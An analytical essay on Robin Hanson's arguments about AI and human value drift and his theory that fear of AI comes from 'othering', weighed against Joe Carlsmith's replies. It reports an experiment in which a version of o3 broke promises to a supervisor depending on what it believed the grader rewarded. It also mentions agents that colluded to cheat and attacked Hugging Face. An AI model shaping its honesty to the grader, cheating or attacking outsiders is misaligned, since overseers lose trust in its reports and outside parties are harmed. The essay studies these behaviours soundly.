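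Hanson does see one important difference between human and AI descendants. Human biology strongly biases people towards certain values, and AIs need not share those biases. All the historical evidence about value drift comes from a single species. Ancient Greeks and modern Americans disagree about slavery, but both love their children and hate humiliation. So even if Hanson is right about every past change in human values, the historical record can't show how far the values of minds without human bodies would drift.

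### Whether useful AIs have human-like values

Carlsmith also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that people train AIs to fit into the human economy to the claim that those AIs will have values like ours. An AI could fit in without sharing our values, just as an accountant who cares only about passing audits could keep books that look identical to those of one who cares about honesty, as long as the audits continue.

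In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to tell the two kinds apart in AI models. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy was taught that the automated grader scoring its answers rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy was taught the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

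| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward. This supports Carlsmith, because a model that keeps its promises under one grader may have no attachment to promises. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it reveals little about how models behave after safety training. The result also partly supports Hanson, who has consistently said that incentives matter more than goodwill, because the late version nearly always kept its word when it expected honesty to be rewarded. But relying on incentives requires someone to judge the AI's work well, and Hanson himself expects owners to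 lose track of what their AIs are doing.

Hanson seems to have been right that early AIs would share human habits. Language models learn from human writing, and Cotra noticed that the agents in the Hugging Face incident pressed each other to make sacrifices "in a very human way". But they did so to cheat, so humanlike behavior is poor evidence that an AI has goals humans would like. In Quillette, Hanson also drew comfort from ems, which are computer emulations of particular human brains. He considers ems far more human than other AIs and expects them to stay cheaper for many tasks, but the AIs now doing human jobs are not ems.

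A reader commented under the post that Hanson assumes AIs will have different values, whereas many worried people think AIs will have nothing worth calling values, only a thoughtless process of optimisation. The reader asked Hanson whether a future in which automated factories build self-driving Teslas and no humans are left would seem good to him.

Whether an AI consistently pursues anything is a separate question from whether anything matters to it. Current agents clearly pursue things, sometimes with great persistence, but neither the experiment nor the incident shows whether they feel anything. Whether AIs have feelings could matter more than any amount of drift, since even human descendants with repugnant values would still enjoy and suffer things. Hanson mentions the fear that AIs would have no experiences, but only as one of the views that tend to go with partiality towards humans,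 and he gives no argument that the fear is wrong.

### Drift as a reason for more control

Suppose Hanson is right about all of this, and human values would drift until our descendants built a world worthless by our standards. Carlsmith points out that anyone who cares about the future being good then has a reason to control it more. Hanson's premises support treating AI and human descendants alike, but they don't imply that people should leave both alone.

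Suppose someone rates the future at 100 if values develop in ways we would endorse after reflection, 10 if human values drift freely, and 5 if AI values drift freely. On these invented scores, AI drift is only 5 points worse than human drift, much as Hanson says, but guiding how values develop would add at least 90 points.

One answer is that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith replies that nearly any being, even one that wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad of the process that gave it its values. He would ask instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they didn't fix ours. Perhaps Aristotle would have agreed that slavery is wrong if someone had explained it well. But that possibility doesn't help Hanson much, because he denies that reason drove the change. He has to say that the Greeks might be horrified by us even after full reflection,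 and that we should still follow their example and not fix our descendants' values.

Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling future minds. He doesn't want to freeze today's opinions, and he distinguishes between influencing which minds come to exist and brainwashing existing ones. He admits that current AI training raises much more serious worries about brainwashing than creating a mind from scratch would.

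Hanson's best reply is probably to deny that a future in which values have drifted would be worthless. He describes AI as civilisation expanding into "mind-space", much as it might expand to other planets, and expects this to add to its total capacity and growth. But he then needs a reason to value capacity and growth regardless of what they are used for. Carlsmith asks whether a universe full of diverse office supplies would be much better than one full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless AI future. Hanson could also say that control is worse than drift. In Quillette, he allowed that a central power able to restrict change worldwide might be worth considering, but insisted that AI was not the fundamental problem.

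### Hanson's later fear of cultural drift

Since 2024 Hanson has treated unguided change in human culture as a serious danger. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he worries that rapid changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason". In a talk that year, summarised in *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he said he was scared. He had made almost the same point about norms in 2023, but as a reason to worry less about AI.

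His explanation is evolutionary. In a passage quoted on *Overcoming Bias*, he says that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single elite world culture, so there is much less variety to select from. Cultures rarely die when there is peace and wealth, so selection is weak. The environment also changes fast, and people admire activists who push for cultural changes that mostly have nothing to do with adapting to it. The main selection pressure left is that some cultures have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

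This is less consistent with the 2023 post than Hanson suggests, though it doesn't flatly contradict it. In the post he argued against judging descendants by how much they resemble us. His later worry is about cultures that stop working, so a familiar civilisation with collapsing birth rates would concern him more than an alien one that was thriving. But in 2023 he treated unreasoned change as normal and didn't suggest that it might bring a civilisation down. By granting that it might, he accepts part of Carlsmith's point that bad drift is a reason to act, though he would act differently.

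One thing Hanson would do is let AIs evolve under competition. In the Overcoming Bias post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is somewhat more hopeful if human-level AI or brain emulations arrive before the present civilisation falls, because people who won't let capitalism run more of human life may let it run much of the AIs' world. People could prevent this by loving AIs so much that they shield them from competition, or by hating them too much. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he sees no reason for digital minds to drift at very different rates from humans if they inherit our habits. He fears that strict controls would stop them from forming their own cultures, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety. He still holds both positions, having published *Don't Other AIs* on 25 September 2026 and *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* four days later.

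His remedy depends on competition among many different AI cultures, and there may not be many. If a few companies supply most AIs, and each runs huge numbers of copies, AI culture could be even more uniform than the human monoculture he complains about. Competition would also favour AI cultures that are productive and spread well, whether or not they treat humans well. Humans would still have to rely on the law for good treatment, which leaves open Carlsmith's question about who enforces the law.

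## Partiality toward humans as an explanation of the disagreement

Hanson also has a theory about why so many thoughtful people reject his answers on foom and on AI descendants. He writes in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that "some of us 'other' the AIs more", meaning that some people are more inclined to treat AIs as alien and suspect because they differ from us. He calls this his best one-factor model of the variation in opinion. If he could know only one thing about people before guessing their views on AI risk, he would choose how strongly they side with humans over AIs. He thinks almost no other division between "us" and "them" makes people so partial.

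The model for this is prejudice among humans. People who favour their own race or gender, or natives over foreigners, usually think worse of the other side's abilities and motives, and they see each side as sharing an essence. Hanson says that people who are partial to humans over AIs likewise tend to believe that:

- human values will change slowly and stay within limits set by a fixed human core
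- good reasons and evidence drive changes in human values, or at least will in future
- goodwill keeps the peace among humans, more than law and competition do
- early AIs will think and value very differently from humans, and will later change further and faster
- AIs will be much alike, selfish, deceptive, and both willing and able to coordinate a violent revolution
- AI experiences matter less than human ones, or AIs will have none

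On the day he published the post, Hanson added a note about his evidence. He wrote that these views tend to go together, and that the correlations would be puzzling if partiality were not an important cause of them.

### What the correlations can establish

Some of the correlations are unsurprising, since anyone who expects AIs to change fast and far will also expect more of them to end up hostile. The link between the human half of the list and the AI half is harder to explain. Whether reason drove past changes in human values is a historical question with no obvious bearing on whether AIs can organise a revolution. If people's answers to the two questions go together, something probably connects them.

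But the correlations can't show what the common factor is. In the simplest statistical model with one hidden factor, the correlation between any two beliefs is the product of their correlations with the factor. If every belief on the list has a correlation of 0.7 with the factor, any two beliefs have a correlation of 0.49, whether the factor is partiality, an earlier judgement that AI is dangerous, or having read the same blogs. People who first concluded that AIs would probably kill everyone, and sided with humans for that reason, could give the same answers as people who started out disliking machines. Hanson grants that seeing differences leads to othering and that othering leads people to see differences. He would then need to show that othering has the larger effect, and his note gives no evidence of that.

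Hanson's conversations may also have produced some of the pattern. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased several of them in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Katja Grace began by saying that she would dislike a future whose dominant values produced nothing she thought good. Hanson replied that human values have always changed and asked what AI would add. Grace then asked whether human values had really changed that much. Mowshowitz, faced with a similar question, said that most people from the past would on reflection endorse most of our values. Both answers resemble items on Hanson's list, and both were replies to his challenge. Anyone who worries more about AI than about their great-grandchildren's values has to give an answer like these, whatever first made them worry.

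Some survey evidence bears on Hanson's theory, though none was collected to test it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and did find two clusters of beliefs, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But the result for the last item on Hanson's list was the opposite of what his theory predicts. Safety researchers, who were the most worried, agreed most strongly that some AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. They averaged 4.29 out of 5, against 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry, and across the whole sample this belief was barely correlated with the others. Probably only seven safety researchers answered, since all nine of the group's reported averages are multiples of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample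 also came from a single fellowship. Finally, believing that AIs may be moral patients is compatible with putting humans first.

Field suggests a different factor, that sceptics know less about safety research. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. This correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and it has the same problem as Hanson's evidence, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

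Hanson's claim that people see AIs as all alike has better support. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports experiments in which one AI's bad act lowered people's moral judgements of AIs in general, but one human's bad act did not lower their judgements of humans in general. This fits the well-known finding that people see outsiders as less varied than their own group. It is evidence of othering, but it doesn't explain why opinions on AI risk differ. Othering could explain that only if the people who worry did it more than the people who don't.

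A study by the Forecasting Research Institute, run in April and May 2023, suggests a different explanation. Eleven people who were very concerned about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks on each other's arguments, and could summarise them well by the end. Their median forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were still 20% and 0.12%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 40% and 30%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Hostility to AIs should make them look dangerous over any period, so a gap that shrinks this much looks more like a disagreement about speed, although the comparison is imperfect because the second question also covered milder outcomes. The groups also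 disagreed about how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, which resembles an item on Hanson's list.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to map the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about causes. For example, Roman Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. The paper makes no claim about why the speakers hold their views. Hanson could accept all of this, since he thinks partiality works by changing what people expect.

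Separating the explanations would require measuring partiality without asking about danger. Researchers could ask people how much human welfare they would give up for the sake of AIs, assuming the AIs were harmless. If Hanson is right, the answers should predict who becomes more worried over the following years. If judgements of danger come first, changes in worry should precede changes in sympathy. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers gave one random group evidence that AIs are safer than they thought, gave another group reasons unrelated to safety to like AIs, and checked whether sympathy rose in the first group or fear fell in the second.

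The poll that opens Hanson's post is weak evidence against a broad version of his theory. It found no meaningful difference in concern about AI between Democrats and Republicans, who disagree sharply about immigrants. So if othering drives fear of AI, it is probably not the general disposition that shapes people's views of foreigners.

### Earlier versions of the diagnosis

Hanson had explained other people's fears of AI for years, and his explanation changed over that time. In his 2019 post *Expand vs Fight in Social Justice, Fertility, Bioconservatism, & AI Risk*, he drew a graph with what you get on one axis and what others get on the other. A curve marks the best combinations available. You can gain by pushing the curve outwards, which also helps others, or by moving along it at their expense. Hanson called pushing the curve "expanding" and moving along it "fighting", and he wanted stronger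 norms against fighting.

He put most concern about AI on the fighting side, along with attempts to control how many children other people have or how they modify their bodies. If a firm loses control of its AI, he argued, the firm bears most of the loss, so outsiders who want to intervene should identify a market failure, such as uncompensated harm to bystanders. He exempted Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because a small team that risked foom would endanger everyone else. The exemption is too narrow, since OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 without any superintelligence being involved. Hanson's usual remedy of liability would cover that case, but applying it means accepting that there is a problem to remedy.

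In 2019, "they" were other people whose choices the worriers wanted to control. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, from June 2022, described a fear of change itself. Hanson compared worries that AI might push a fragile culture out of its safe range with worries about admitting too many foreigners, letting the young question tradition, or allowing gay marriage. He called such fears "deep and reasonable" but thought that people who had them should try to slow change in general. By spring 2023, "they" were the AIs themselves. In a later post, *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, he wrote that "hate" and "intolerance" were not too strong as words for this attitude.

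These diagnoses have different implications. Someone who fears change should also be wary of genetic engineering and space settlement, but someone who sees AIs as "other" need not be. Yudkowsky, who according to Carlsmith "wants to eat the galaxies", is a poor example of someone who fears change. The 2023 version fits him better, and it includes him in a diagnosis from which Hanson had earlier exempted him.

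### Fertile factions

Besides offering this psychological explanation, Hanson argues that the feeling against AIs is a mistake. He gave the fullest version of the argument in *Fertile Factions*, published on 3 May 2023, eight days before the synthesis.

The argument starts from evolution. A faction is fertile if its members carry more of your genes or ideas than the rest of the population does. Nations, religions, professions and fandoms can all qualify, and genetic or cultural selection can directly favour a habit of supporting such groups. Other factions, such as genders and generations, are infertile. Favouring your own gender at the expense of the other won't normally spread your genes, since reproduction needs both and keeps them in balance. Favouring your generation over later ones won't either, since your descendants belong to the later ones.

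Hanson's next premise is that factions which resist expansion into new territory are usually infertile too. He imagines Earth loyalists who want to ban space travel because the settlers might grow rich and leave Earth a backwater. Suppose Earth has 10 billion people, a tenth of whom follow some religion, and space could hold 90 billion more. If the settlers are a cross-section of humanity, the religion keeps its tenth and grows from 1 billion followers to 10 billion. Even if only 2% of the settlers follow it, it grows to 2.8 billion, although its share falls to 2.8%. So a ban would help only those who expect to do unusually badly out of settlement, and only if they care more about their share than their numbers.

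His second example is mirror life, built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Mirror children would need special food but would be immune to ordinary diseases. Some parents might want them, and other people might form a faction to stop those parents. Hanson thinks opposing AI is the same kind of mistake as opposing mirror children, at least if the AIs are not permanently enslaved. AIs could hold our ideas, laugh, love, and join our religions and professions. This is why he likens the expansion into "mind-space" to settling other planets.

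Since selection would not have directly produced loyalty to infertile factions, Hanson concludes that people have over-generalised from fertile ones and favour whatever resembles them. AIs feel about as different from them as anything can. He adds that moral philosophy teaches people to trust their intuitions less, and that philosophers especially distrust intuitions that arose by historical accident or hide a bias towards one's own group.

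### Whether the feeling is a mistake

The AI example fits Hanson's definition worse than the other two. Settlers on Mars would have human genes, and mirror children could presumably carry mirror copies of their parents' genes, but AIs have no genes. Measured by genes, humanity is about as fertile as a faction can be when the rival is AI, and the instinct to defend it makes evolutionary sense even if no ancestor ever met an AI. Hanson therefore has to base his case on ideas. In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* he notes that cultural evolution has been the main driver of human evolution for at least 10,000 years. This is a reason to count ideas as well, but it hardly justifies ignoring genes.

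Whether AIs would carry our ideas is also in dispute. A commenter on *Fertile Factions* pointed out that if artificial minds turned out completely alien, supporting them would end our ideas and mental features. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson tells Grace that ChatGPT does care about Star Trek versus Star Wars, because people made it care. She answers that it can briefly pretend to. The comparison with settling space is also weak because Mars is separate from Earth, while AIs will use the same land, electricity and courts as humans. People who remain human therefore have more to fear from AIs than people on Earth would from settlers on Mars.

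Even if the feeling is an evolutionary misfire, it doesn't follow that anyone should give it up. Hanson himself compares it to sex, where selection for fertile sex also produced a taste for many infertile kinds. Few people consider contraception an error for that reason. Explaining where an intuition came from doesn't settle whether it is correct. The explanation would undermine the intuition if people would have had it whether or not AIs were dangerous, and if they had no other grounds for it, but many worried people do offer other grounds. Hanson answers that few moral thinkers would give priority to raw fear of someone whose only crime is that they might one day be different, but most people who have the fear would reject that description of it. A commenter under *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* noted that humans also evolved to fear predators, parasites and hostile tribes, often rightly.

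Hanson applies the more lenient standard to himself. He thinks the likely influence of autism on his view doesn't obviously make the view wrong. That is reasonable, and people with the opposite reaction can say the same about theirs.

Some partiality may need no defence of this kind. Parents who favour their own children don't usually believe that other children matter less. In his conversation with Grace, Hanson described values as a ladder of abstraction. You might accept the loss of a song if hip-hop survives, the loss of hip-hop if music survives, and the loss of music if people still enjoy something equally complex and difficult. He saw no principle for choosing where to stop. Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. Hanson's puzzle is a good one, but people draw lines without a principle all the time, and the lack of one is no reason to retreat to the most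 abstract value.

### Carlsmith's reconstruction

Carlsmith reduces the charge of othering to three steps. First, worried people fear future AIs far more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, seize power and property, or have values that would make the future nearly worthless. Second, these beliefs are false. Third, the extra fear is therefore best understood as arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

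As Carlsmith notes, the argument depends mainly on its second step. If AIs really are more dangerous than human descendants, the evidence explains the fear and no theory of bias is needed. The diagnosis of bias therefore can't show that the danger is small, because it assumes that it is. The third claim also doesn't strictly follow from the second, since people can be wrong about AI through honest error, just as they can overestimate the risk of flying without being prejudiced.

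He replies that Yudkowsky and others who are extremely worried are generally happy to care about AI welfare, at least in the sense of something like happy sentience, and don't mind that AI minds are made of silicon. He does think that discussions of AI risk pay too little attention to the conflict between fearing AIs and caring about them. He also argues that some differences warrant fear. If Bob likes to murder, it is fine to keep power away from him. Liberal tolerance has always had limits, and critics of racism usually object that racists overlook something everyone shares, such as personhood or the ability to feel. Anyone making the same kind of objection to people worried about AI would need to explain what humans and AIs share.

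Carlsmith's next essay offers Hanson some support. Yudkowsky distrusts AIs with total power because their values would differ from ours, and he thinks small differences can ruin everything when a very powerful agent pursues its values to the limit. But humans also differ in their values. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a life of perfect experiences inside a machine, which Yudkowsky has given as an example of a future without value. Applied consistently, the argument would also be a reason to distrust those friends with total power, and perhaps everyone except oneself.

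This suggests a better test of partiality than a list of correlated beliefs, which is to ask whether someone who would refuse unlimited power to any AI would also refuse it to any human. If so, they are worried about power, and Hanson's diagnosis doesn't apply to them. If they would trust a randomly chosen human with it, they need a reason for the difference. Humans' shared bodies, genes and upbringing may provide one, but Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has yet shown that these similarities are enough.
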